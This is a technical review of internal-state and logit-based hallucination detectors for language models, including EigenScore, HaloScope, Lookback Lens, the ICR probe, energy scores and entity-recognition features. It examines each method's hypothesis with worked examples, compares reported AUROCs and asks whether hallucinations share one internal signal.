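Sorting answers into groups forces a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same. *INSIDE*, a 2024 paper by Chen, Liu and colleagues, avoids the decision by comparing hidden states. It samples K answers, takes a middle-layer hidden state from the end of each, and centres the vectors. Multiplying every pair of vectors together gives a K-by-K table Σ of how similar the answers are. The *EigenScore* is

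$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log(\lambda_i+\alpha)$$

Here I is the identity matrix, α is a small constant such as 0.001, and the λ are the eigenvalues of Σ, which measure how far the vectors extend in each of K independent directions. For three answers whose vectors have length 1, the eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0 if the vectors coincide, and the score is −4.2. If the vectors are at right angles, all three eigenvalues are 1, and the score is about 0. A higher score means more varied answers, so EigenScore depends on the same hypothesis as semantic entropy and also misses errors that the model repeats.

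Du, Xiao and Li's *HaloScope*, also from 2024, needs only one answer per question, but it needs a large pool of them. The pool mixes correct and hallucinated answers without any labels. HaloScope centres the hidden states of the pool and finds the directions along which they vary most, using singular value decomposition. It then scores each answer by how far it lies along the top k directions:

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,(f_i\cdot v_j)^2$$

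In this formula, $f_i$ is the centred hidden state of answer i, $v_j$ is a direction, and $\sigma_j$ (a number here, not the squeezing function) measures how much the pool varies along that direction. If there is only one direction and $\sigma_1 = 4$, an answer 3 units along it scores 36, and an answer half a unit along it scores 1. The method provisionally labels answers that score above a cut-off as hallucinations and the rest as truths, then trains a small classifier to separate the two sets.

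The hypothesis is that hallucinated answers stand out along the main directions of variation. The decomposition doesn't guarantee this, since in a pool with both one-word answers and paragraphs, the main direction could easily reflect length. HaloScope fits the directions without labels, but it uses a small labelled validation set to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off.

Bhatnagar and colleagues tested HaloScope on a Llama 2 model's answers and found AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.77, lower than those of semantic entropy on all four datasets. Their results for other models are harder to use because the HaloScope figures for two of the datasets are identical to two decimal places for Qwen and for Gemma, which looks like a copying error. Zhang and colleagues also tested LLM-Check, a 2024 score that likewise needs no training, and it scored between 0.52 and 0.58 throughout.

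### Attention to the source

When a model summarises a document, it can go wrong by relying on the text it has already written and too little on the document. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues' *Lookback Lens* (2024) measures this balance from attention weights. For each attention head, and for each token that the model generates, it computes

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}+\bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

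The first average is the attention weight per token of the prompt, including the document, and the second is the weight per token generated so far. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on a 100-token prompt and 40% on 20 generated tokens. The averages are 0.006 and 0.02, and the ratio, which is the first average divided by the sum of the two, is 0.23. Most of the weight is on the prompt, but a generated token gets, on average, more than three times as much as a prompt token.

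A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 such ratios for each token. Lookback Lens averages each ratio over a stretch of text and feeds the averages to a logistic regression, trained on stretches labelled as supported or unsupported by the document. The classifier can give any head a positive or negative weight, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model neglected the document, although the method was motivated by the idea that such neglect leads to unsupported text.

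These labels and SAPLMA's differ from correctness labels in opposite ways. Here, a true statement counts as an error if the document doesn't support it, as it did for early summarisation researchers. For a trivia question without a document, the only context is the question, and it is unclear why a model would attend to it less when giving a wrong birthday than when giving a right one.

### Change from layer to layer

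None of the detectors so far measures how a hidden state changes as it passes through the layers. A further group does. *D²HScore* (2025) gives the formula for one such measure, the Chain-of-Embedding score of Wang and colleagues (2025). For each step from one layer to the next, it takes the distance M that the hidden state moves and the angle A by which it turns, both relative to the overall change from the first state to the last:

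$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_{\ell},h_{\ell+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)}-\frac{A(h_{\ell},h_{\ell+1})}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

For example, suppose a two-dimensional state starts at (1, 0) and, two layers later, ends at (0, 1). If it goes straight through (0.5, 0.5), the distance and angle terms cancel, and the score is 0. If it goes through (1, 1) instead, it covers more distance while turning by the same angle, and the score is 0.21. The score uses no labels or sampling, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a measure of confidence. The link between this kind of indirect path and confidence is much less obvious than the link between varied answers and ignorance.

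Zhang and colleagues ask which part of the network is responsible for each change. Each update is the sum of an attention term and a feed-forward term, and they regard the feed-forward term as retrieving stored knowledge. Their *ICR score* compares directions rather than the sizes of the two terms, because the feed-forward network takes the attention output as part of its input and may simply reinforce it.

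The calculation has three steps. The first is to average the attention that token i pays to every token j over all the heads of the layer. The second is to measure how far the update to token i points towards the hidden state of each token j:

$$p_{i,j} = \frac{\Delta x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

(The printed formula divides by the length of $x_i$, but the accompanying text describes a projection onto $x_j$, which requires the length of $x_j$.) A softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. The last step is to compare the two sets of shares over the tokens that receive the most attention, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69 in nats:

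$$\text{ICR}_i = \text{JSD}(\text{Proj}_i,\text{Attn}_i)$$

Suppose a token's attention over three tokens is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the update's shares over the same three tokens are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ICR score is 0.007. If they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is 0.25. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward network did.

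The formula does not establish that interpretation. Attention heads transform the other tokens' hidden states before adding them in, so even an update that came entirely from attention could point away from the attended tokens. The score could then be high even if the feed-forward network contributed nothing.

The ICR score detects hallucinations moderately well without training. On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, the score from layer 11 of Qwen2.5 alone had an AUROC of 0.77. For their final detector, Zhang and colleagues average each layer's score over tokens and train a small classifier on these averages with correctness labels. It has fewer than 16,000 parameters, whereas SAPLMA has about 1.1 million for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The ICR classifier had the highest AUROC of the six methods they compared in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. SAPLMA did better in the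 other two, both on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The largest gains were on SQuAD, where the model answers from a passage. The ICR classifier scored 0.75 to 0.81 there, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 for SAPLMA.

*HalluSAE* (2026) describes hallucination as a phase transition, an abrupt change of state like water turning to ice. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in which each entry should stand for one concept. From these entries it computes an energy for each layer. In hallucinated samples, the energy rose significantly from the early layers to the late ones, and a small subset of the entries accounted for most of the rise. However, a rise between groups of layers is not enough to show a phase transition, because the rise could be gradual.

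### Energy at the output

If the last layers really do discard signs of confidence, the model's output should be a poor place to look for them. Several detectors nevertheless use the *logits*, the numbers that go into the final softmax. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For instance, a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has the same probabilities as one with 7, 6 and 5, namely 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Perplexity ignores the overall size of the logits, but an energy score keeps it:

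$$E = -T\log\sum_{k}\exp(z_k/T)$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token k and T is a temperature, which *D²HScore* sets to 0.7. When T is 1, the two sets of logits have energies of −2.4 and −7.4. The formula comes from 2020 work on detecting inputs unlike the training data.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of semantic entropy. The method also groups sampled answers by meaning, but it scores them by the energy of their logits instead of their probabilities. Ten identical answers always have a semantic entropy of 0, but their energy can differ from one question to another. Ma and colleagues report significantly better detection. The method assumes that larger logits reflect better knowledge, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this because its penalty depends only on the probabilities.

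Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare two quantities from neighbouring steps. Their score for token i is

$$\Delta E_i = z_i[x_i]-\log\sum_{k}\exp(z_{i+1}[k])$$

The first term is the logit that the token had when the model chose it. The second combines all the logits at the next step. If "Rome" had a logit of 5 and the logits at the next step are 2, 1 and 0, the spilled energy is 2.6. Minut and colleagues report higher values for wrong answers than for right ones in their arithmetic tests. The formula given here is their expanded version, but their definitions of the two energies imply the opposite sign. The sign matters because reversing the final score would turn an AUROC of 0.73 into 0.27.

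Their reason for comparing the two terms comes from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a token given the text before it is a fraction:

$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i})=\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_i)}{p(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

When these fractions are multiplied, the numerator of each cancels the denominator of the next. A softmax is also a fraction, with the exponential of the chosen logit as its numerator and a sum of exponentials as its denominator. Minut and colleagues argue that if the numerator of one softmax represents the same text as the denominator of the next, the two should be equal, and a difference means that something has gone wrong. They add that nothing in the architecture or the training makes the two equal.

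Correct language modelling doesn't require them to be equal either. If the logits at the next step were 7, 6 and 5 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would stay the same, but the spilled energy for "Rome" would be −2.4 instead of 2.6. A model with perfect probabilities could therefore have any amount of spilled energy. The score may still correlate with error, but the chain rule doesn't explain why.

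Minut and colleagues tested the score on nine benchmarks, counting any kind of error as a hallucination, including bias and failures of common sense. For an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, the score's AUROC averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.48 on film reviews to 0.93 on one set of multi-step questions. The comparison probes, from earlier work by Orgad and colleagues, averaged 0.64 over all pairings of training and test datasets, and 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset.

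The method needs no training, but its results depend on which tokens are scored and how their scores are combined. The score works best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome" in "The capital of Italy is Rome", because punctuation and the first words of sentences often produce false alarms. For open-ended questions, a second language model has to find these tokens, and it succeeded in 87 to 94% of cases. If the answer has several tokens, their spilled energies have to be reduced to one number. Taking the smallest gives the average of 0.73, while taking the largest gives 0.50, which is chance. This choice also affects the baseline, the plain logit of the chosen token. For the untuned Llama 3 model, the main results list 0.69 for spilled energy and 0.57 for the plain logit, but the logit figure uses the largest value. Using the smallest value raises it to 0.73, higher than spilled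 energy.

In the arithmetic tests, spilled energy separated correct sums of 13-digit numbers from wrong ones even when the error was no larger than 10. However, Minut and colleagues made the wrong sums by adding random amounts to the right ones instead of using errors the models had made. The score may therefore have detected unexpected digits rather than a process that leads a model to produce wrong ones.

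### What each detector assumes about hallucination

The table lists each detector with the hypothesis behind it. "Answers needed" is the number of answers the model generates for each new question. Turning any of the scores into a yes-or-no verdict also requires choosing a threshold.

| Quantity | Answers needed | Labels for fitting | Settings that labels can tune | Hypothesis about hallucination |
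|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA: hidden state of a statement | 1 | True and false statements | Layer | The model has an internal record of truth, which its output can contradict |
| DRIFT: hidden states of one middle layer | 1, or none if it uses only the question | Correctness labels | Layer, type of classifier | The model is uncertain, and its middle layers show it |
| Semantic entropy | About 10 | None | Number of answers, randomness of sampling | The model doesn't know, so its answers vary |
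| Semantic entropy probe | 1, or none if it uses only the question | None for correctness; entropy supplies the targets | Layer, token | The hidden state already shows that answers would vary |
| EigenScore | Several | None | Layer, number of answers | Varied answers have hidden states that spread out |
| HaloScope | 1, plus a pool of unlabelled answers | None; a cut-off supplies provisional labels | Layer, number of directions, cut-off | Hallucinations stand out along the main directions of variation |
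| Lookback ratio | 1 | Supported and unsupported stretches of text | Length of the stretches | The model neglects its source |
| Chain-of-Embedding score | 1 | None | Choice of tokens | The hidden state takes an unusual path through the layers |
| ICR Probe: direction of updates against attention | 1 | Correctness labels | Number of tokens compared | The balance between context and stored knowledge is different |
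| Semantic Energy | Several | None | Temperature, number of answers | Low confidence shows in the size of the logits |
| Spilled energy | 1, plus a second model for open-ended answers | None | Sign, way of combining tokens | Quantities that should match at neighbouring steps differ |

These hypotheses link hallucination to ignorance, inconsistency, neglect of the source or instability inside the network, and a hallucination can fit one and not another. If a model has no record of someone's birthday and gives ten different dates in ten attempts, semantic entropy is at its maximum, but the lookback ratio is of little use because there is no document to neglect. If a document places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town and the model answers "Paris" ten times when asked what the document states, semantic entropy is 0, while the lookback ratio could well be low. A classifier trained on trivia might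 score this answer as correct, since the Games were in Paris. Two detectors can therefore get the same AUROC on a mixed benchmark while detecting different errors.

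## Do wrong answers come from a different internal process than right ones?

The regime claim is that hallucinations come from a different process than correct answers do. The best evidence comes from questions about names. If a model has learned nothing about a basketball player, it can't recall where he was born, so its computation before answering might differ from what it does when it recalls a stored fact.

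### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a difference in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked two sizes of the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They left out the names in between.

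For each name, they passed the hidden state at its last token through a sparse autoencoder, which turns it into a long list of *features*, most of them zero. Each feature got a score for how well it picks out unknown names:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

Here f is the share of prompts in each group on which the feature is active. A feature active on 70% of prompts with unknown names and 5% of those with known names would score 0.65. To find a general feature, Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score of the four was highest. It is active on the made-up player Wilson Brown and the film title "20 Angry Men", while its counterpart for known names is active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

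They then tested these features in the chat version of the model, which sometimes refuses to answer. When they added the unknown-name feature's vector to the smaller Gemma model's hidden states, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the vector could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name vector reduced refusals only slightly, although it did make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

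The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so these experiments show the effect of an unusually large intervention. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by altering the weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction when it refuses.

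Recognition also affects recall. Some attention heads in the later layers retrieve facts about a name, and these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name vector, the heads attended less to the name, even if it was known.

These results separate recognised names from unrecognised ones, and refusals from answers, but the regime claim requires a difference between wrong and right answers. In a further experiment, Ferrando and colleagues removed all refusals and looked for features that differ between wrong and right answers. The best one in Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73 for wrong answers, so when a wrong answer was paired with a right one, the right one scored higher about a quarter of the time. The feature is also active on news text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

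### Refusal by default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, refusal is the default and recognising an entity suppresses it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. Features that promote such replies seem to be active on any question from a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activity. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball". When researchers switched on the known-answer features during the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

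This arrangement suggests how some hallucinations arise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. The features for known entities were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name even though it didn't have the answer. Suppressing these features strengthened the ones that promote refusal. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts and very strong interventions. Contrary to one prediction, switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan.

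Even if the account is right, it doesn't show that errors come from a separate process. Recognition suppresses refusal before correct answers too. The Karpathy answer goes wrong because the model recognises the person but lacks the particular fact.

Kazei found the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. It answered 235 of 784 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. The questions it refused were all about events after its training data ends. A probe on the last layer separated refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.94. Using samples of 30 questions, Kazei then pushed hidden states along the probe's direction. A push slightly shorter than a typical hidden state made 97% of the wrong answers open with a refusal phrase, usually starting with "As", but only 30% became full refusals. A push in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong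 answers and left 93% of correct answers correct. The direction therefore controls how a reply begins and has little effect on whether the model can produce the fact.

Kazei also searched 32,768 autoencoder features for one that marks wrong answers, and found only features for topic, phrasing and answer format. In this model, a hallucination looks like an ordinary attempt to answer when the fact is missing, which counts against the regime claim. But the search covered a single layer, and the features captured only about half the variation in the hidden states. Other models may differ. In Llama 3.2 3B, a probe for correctness beat the best prediction from the question's features by about 25 percentage points on the trivia dataset PopQA, compared with about 4 points in Qwen.

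Whether a model refuses or answers by default probably depends on how developers train it after its initial training. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found the same split in a panel of models asked about named entities: one group often refused, and the other always produced a confident biography. We can't tell from this behaviour which internal features are responsible.

### Errors that look like recall

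A model can also make mistakes about people it has learned a lot about. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such errors come from the same process as correct recall. In their example, a model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. His name and the city often appear together in training text, and the same association could produce a correct answer to a question about his political career.

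To test this, they gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They marked each answer right or wrong, then reran the prompts while blocking attention to the tokens of the person's name, so the model had to continue the sentence without information about its subject. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two output distributions measures how much the answer depended on the name.

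Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.9 with the name and 0.1 without it. If we treat all other answers as one, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If the probability falls only from 0.2 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.01 nats.

Cheang and colleagues compared the divergence of each wrong answer with the average divergence of the correct answers. They called a wrong answer above that average an *associated hallucination* and any other an *unassociated hallucination*. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. For Mistral-7B-v0.3 the share was 14%.

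Inside LLaMA, associated hallucinations resembled correct answers on several measures. The hidden states of the name had about the same length for associated hallucinations and correct answers, but were about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated hallucinations. By layer 25, the last hidden states of different prompts had an average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues attribute this higher similarity to a weaker flow of information from the name, which leaves the states mostly reflecting the shared wording of the prompts.

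Associated hallucinations are also more common in answers about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views and found that 94% of answers about the least popular group were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. For the most popular group, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 29% of the errors about the most popular people, whom users presumably ask about most.

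Next, they tested how well detectors separate each type of error from correct answers. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, and tested all the detectors on 200 of each. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Detector | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
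| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Wikipedia page views, shown in the last row, detect unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes do, even though page views contain no information about what happens inside LLaMA. Much of what the probes detect could therefore be how obscure the person is.

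In a final experiment, Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 prompts it had got right. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had led to associated ones, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. Each group had 200 prompts, so the last two rates differ by only three prompts, and the training made the model no more likely to refuse when it had made an associated error than when it had been right. Training it on associated hallucinations instead raised refusals on new prompts of that type to only 33%. This fits the idea that the model has no clear internal difference between associated hallucinations and correct answers to learn from, although training lasted only one pass over 2,000 examples, and longer training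 might find one.

### How far the labels determine the result

Dependence on the name is a matter of degree, but the threshold sorts errors into two groups. If the average divergence of correct answers is 0.30, an error at 0.31 is classed as associated and one at 0.29 as unassociated, although the model may well have produced both in the same way. A different threshold would change the 16% figure and could change the AUROCs.

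Using the average divergence of the correct answers as the threshold also makes the comparison uneven. Cheang and colleagues keep all the correct answers in one group, though some fall below the average unless they all have the same divergence. A wrong answer with a divergence of 0.25 then counts as lacking a strong association, while a correct answer with the same divergence counts as recall. A more even comparison could split the correct answers at the same threshold and test whether a detector separates right from wrong answers when both depend little on the name. If it can't, its high AUROC on unassociated hallucinations reflects dependence on the name rather than error.

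Part of the result also follows from how the errors were labelled. Cheang and colleagues sort errors by the effect of blocking attention to the name, so attention to the name is expected to matter more for associated hallucinations than for unassociated ones. They acknowledge this, but reply that two other interventions, which play no part in the labelling, show the same pattern. Corrupting either the name's hidden states or the last token's hidden state has a strong effect on correct answers and associated hallucinations and a weaker effect on unassociated hallucinations.

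The reply is only partly convincing. The name's hidden states can influence later tokens only through attention. If blocking that attention barely changes the output, corrupting the name's hidden states is unlikely to change it much either. The last token's hidden state provides a more independent test.

The sorting may also select for confidence. If a model spreads its probability over hundreds of possible fathers, its output may already be close to what it would produce without the name, so blocking the name will change little. Cheang and colleagues find that output distributions are flatter for unassociated hallucinations. The way they chose the examples could therefore partly explain why answer probability performs poorly on associated hallucinations.

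The results for trained probes are harder to explain away. The labelling would not prevent a hidden state from containing a signal of truth that separates associated hallucinations from correct answers, and the probes had 2,000 labelled examples to learn it from. The best probe reached 0.69 for LLaMA (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) and 0.63 for Mistral. The groups therefore differ inside the model, but the difference this probe found is small. Other probes might do better, because this one used only the last layer and Bhatnagar and colleagues got their best results from earlier layers.

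The evidence counts against the regime claim for associated hallucinations. For unassociated ones, it supports the more limited claim that guessing differs internally from recall. If guessing is the process behind the errors, the regime claim also requires wrong guesses to differ internally from correct ones, which the evidence here does not test.

### What a single AUROC hides

Most benchmarks combine all errors into one AUROC. Suppose a detector scores 0.90 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.60 on associated ones, with the same correct answers as the comparison for both. Because AUROC is a share of pairs, the combined figure is the average of the two, weighted by how common each type is. With the 84:16 mix from LLaMA,

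$$\text{AUROC} = 0.84\times 0.90 + 0.16\times 0.60 = 0.852$$

The detector is not much better than chance on about one error in six, even though its combined AUROC is 0.85. A small gain on the easier type of error can also raise the combined AUROC more than a large gain on the harder type. Raising the AUROC on unassociated hallucinations from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts the combined AUROC to 0.89, while raising the AUROC on associated ones from 0.60 to 0.80 lifts the combined AUROC only to 0.88.

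The figure also changes with the questions, even with the same detector. Among the most popular people in Cheang and colleagues' data, the mix of errors is about 71:29, which gives 0.81. If a model learned to refuse most questions about obscure people, it would produce fewer unassociated hallucinations, and the same detector would look even worse.

### Errors despite stored knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate errors a model makes when its weights lack the correct answer (HK−) from errors it makes despite having the answer (HK+). They report that HK+ errors are common across models and datasets, and that treating the two types separately helps to reduce hallucinations. They also find that different models hallucinate on different examples, and recommend building a separate training set of hallucinations for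 each model's detector.

When a model gives a wrong answer despite having the right one, something must go wrong between storage and output. The cause could be a distinct faulty process or ordinary competition between associations. If a model associates both "Chicago" and "Honolulu" with Obama's birthplace, the same computation might produce the right city under one wording of the question and the wrong one under another.

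Kim and colleagues use their rewording test to sort errors by this sensitivity. They put questions from the factual datasets TriviaQA and SimpleQA to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. If the first answer was wrong, they ran the test with up to 30 rewordings and gave the question one of three labels:

- A *recoverable error* (their "semantic illusion") is one that at least one variant corrects.
- An *expressed uncertainty* is a case in which no variant gives the correct answer and the model openly expresses doubt in at least one.
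- A *persistent error* (their "confabulation") is one in which every variant gives a confident wrong answer.

Labels based on about ten rewordings agree well with those based on all 30. Kim and colleagues also checked that the rewordings did not contain hints that made the correct answer more likely.

Even without hints, a correct answer under one rewording doesn't prove that the model had stored it. Suppose a model never learned the month of someone's birthday and guesses a month at random for each rewording. It has a 58% chance of guessing right at least once in ten rewordings, and a 93% chance in thirty, so the test would often count ignorance as a recoverable error. A lucky guess is less likely when a question has many possible answers.

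Kim and colleagues applied the labels twice, the second time adding an instruction that invites the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain. The table gives the share of each label, based on ten rewordings, and the average miss rate (the share of wrong answers not flagged) of seven uncertainty-based detectors.

| Label | Share without invitation | Missed | Share with invitation | Missed |
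|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent error | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Recoverable error | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

The detectors missed persistent and recoverable errors about equally often when the model wasn't invited to express doubt. With the invitation, they missed half of the persistent errors that remained, which are the ones the model still asserts. These figures are averages over very different detectors, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so the small differences in the table mean little.

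The invitation also shows why Kim and colleagues warn that the labels are not intrinsic properties of the model. They gave the detectors only the original question. A model can give that question the same confident wrong answer, with the same hidden states, and the error's label can still change from "persistent" to "expressed uncertainty" because the model said "I don't know" to a different prompt. The label describes how the model behaves across a chosen set of prompts, so it can't by itself identify the process behind one answer.

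The type of error still affected which detectors worked. Detectors that read internal activity flagged a larger share of persistent errors than of recoverable ones, whatever the number of rewordings. They also did better on persistent errors than detectors based on the wording of the answer or on agreement between repeated answers. Detectors based on wording did best on expressed uncertainty and worst on persistent errors, which contain no words of doubt. Only four of the methods read internal activity, and some of those also use other signals, so this is a modest advantage for internal detectors rather than evidence of a process specific to persistent errors.

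Recoverable errors were also easier to correct than persistent ones. The seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged, but only about 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors. This fits the idea that persistent errors often come from missing information, although even these methods did better on recoverable errors.

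### Do the classifications agree?

The tests for these categories measure different things, so the categories don't always match up. Some errors will fit a pattern in which unassociated hallucinations come from ignorance and always persist, while associated hallucinations occur despite knowledge and can be corrected by rewording. But it is easy to construct cases in which the tests disagree, such as the four in the table.

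| Error | Dependence on the name | Correct answer stored? | Rewording test | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned a birthday and gives a different wrong date each time | Unassociated | No | Persistent | Vary |
| The model never learned a birth month but guesses it correctly under one rewording | Unassociated | No | Recoverable | Vary |
| The model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, never learned "Honolulu" and always answers "Chicago" | Associated | No | Persistent | Agree |
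| The model has the same association but learned "Honolulu" too, and one rewording elicits it | Associated | Yes | Recoverable | May agree until the wording changes |

Researchers also define "confabulation" differently. Farquhar and colleagues use it for the varying errors that semantic entropy can detect. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no tested variant corrects, whether or not the wrong answers vary. The unlearned birthday in the first row fits both definitions, but answering "Chicago" every time fits only the second. Kazei uses the word for any confident wrong answer.

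Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and used their consistency to detect hallucinations. For LLaMA, the AUROC was 0.84 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 on associated ones. This suggests that unassociated hallucinations tend to vary, as guesses should, while associated ones tend to be nearly as consistent as correct answers.

Internal detectors do relatively well on persistent errors in Kim and colleagues' tests but poorly on associated hallucinations in Cheang and colleagues' tests. These results are compatible if most persistent errors are guesses about things the model never learned, like the birthday. If many of them are strong false associations, like "Chicago", differences between the detectors, models or questions would have to explain the conflict. Running the attention-blocking test and the rewording test on the same errors would show which is the case.

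## Is there one signal common to all hallucinations?

A probe fitted on trivia learns only to separate wrong answers to trivia questions from right ones. If all hallucinations share an internal signal, a probe that has found it should also score errors higher than correct answers in law, in medicine and in Arabic. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly argues that if a model's representation of truthfulness is general enough, probes should detect the model's falsehoods in any domain. Researchers check whether a signal is this general with *transfer* tests, fitting a detector on one dataset and scoring it on another.

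### From one dataset to the next

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, first improved the probe by applying it to the *exact answer tokens*. Earlier researchers had mostly used the last token of the prompt or of the response. VentureBeat's *Study finds LLMs can identify their own mistakes* describes exact answer tokens as those that would change the correctness of the response if modified. In "The prize went to the Norwegian writer Jon Fosse that year", these are the tokens of "Jon Fosse". Probes on these tokens detected errors better than existing methods.

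Orgad and colleagues tested variants of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 on ten datasets, including maths problems and sentiment analysis as well as factual questions. They found that the probes' generalisation was "skill-specific", which they take as a challenge to the idea of universal truthfulness features. Consistent with this, Minut and colleagues later found that these probes did much worse across datasets than within one.

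Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a shortcut that could explain some of these losses. On RAGTruth, a dataset of responses based on supplied material, a detector can score well by recognising which task a response belongs to. The three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's data-to-text responses, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71 on the test set. SAPLMA scored 0.70 and a semantic entropy probe 0.71. Two versions of ReDeEP, a detector that combines attention to the source with the influence of the feed-forward networks, scored 0.73 and 0.75.

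Tested on one task at a time, the first version of ReDeEP scored only 0.40 on data-to-text, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe on the last token's hidden state identified those prompts perfectly. A detector could therefore do well on the full dataset by recognising the prompt's format.

When Dubanowska and colleagues fitted five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, the AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors without trained weights can also transfer poorly between datasets. With LLaMA-3 8B, ReDeEP scored 0.62 on the Dolly dataset when its settings came from Dolly, and 0.50 when they came from RAGTruth.

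The way they chose layers may exaggerate the failure to transfer. For each trained probe, they used the layer that worked best on the three tasks combined, which could be the layer that best distinguishes data-to-text prompts from the others. At that layer, their linear probe scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even when they trained and tested it on the same task, so its score had little room to fall on a different task. A probe on another layer might have transferred better.

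Zhang and colleagues trained their ICR classifier on each of four English question datasets and tested it on the others. On the unseen datasets, it had a higher AUROC than SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probes, and its AUROC fell less on average. They also found that the average ICR score follows much the same curve through the layers of Qwen2.5 on all four datasets, peaking around layers 10 to 15, and they suggest that the curve reflects an intrinsic property of the model. That may be right, but it doesn't show that errors have a common signal, because a curve averaged over right and wrong answers can stay the same across datasets while the difference between right and wrong answers changes.

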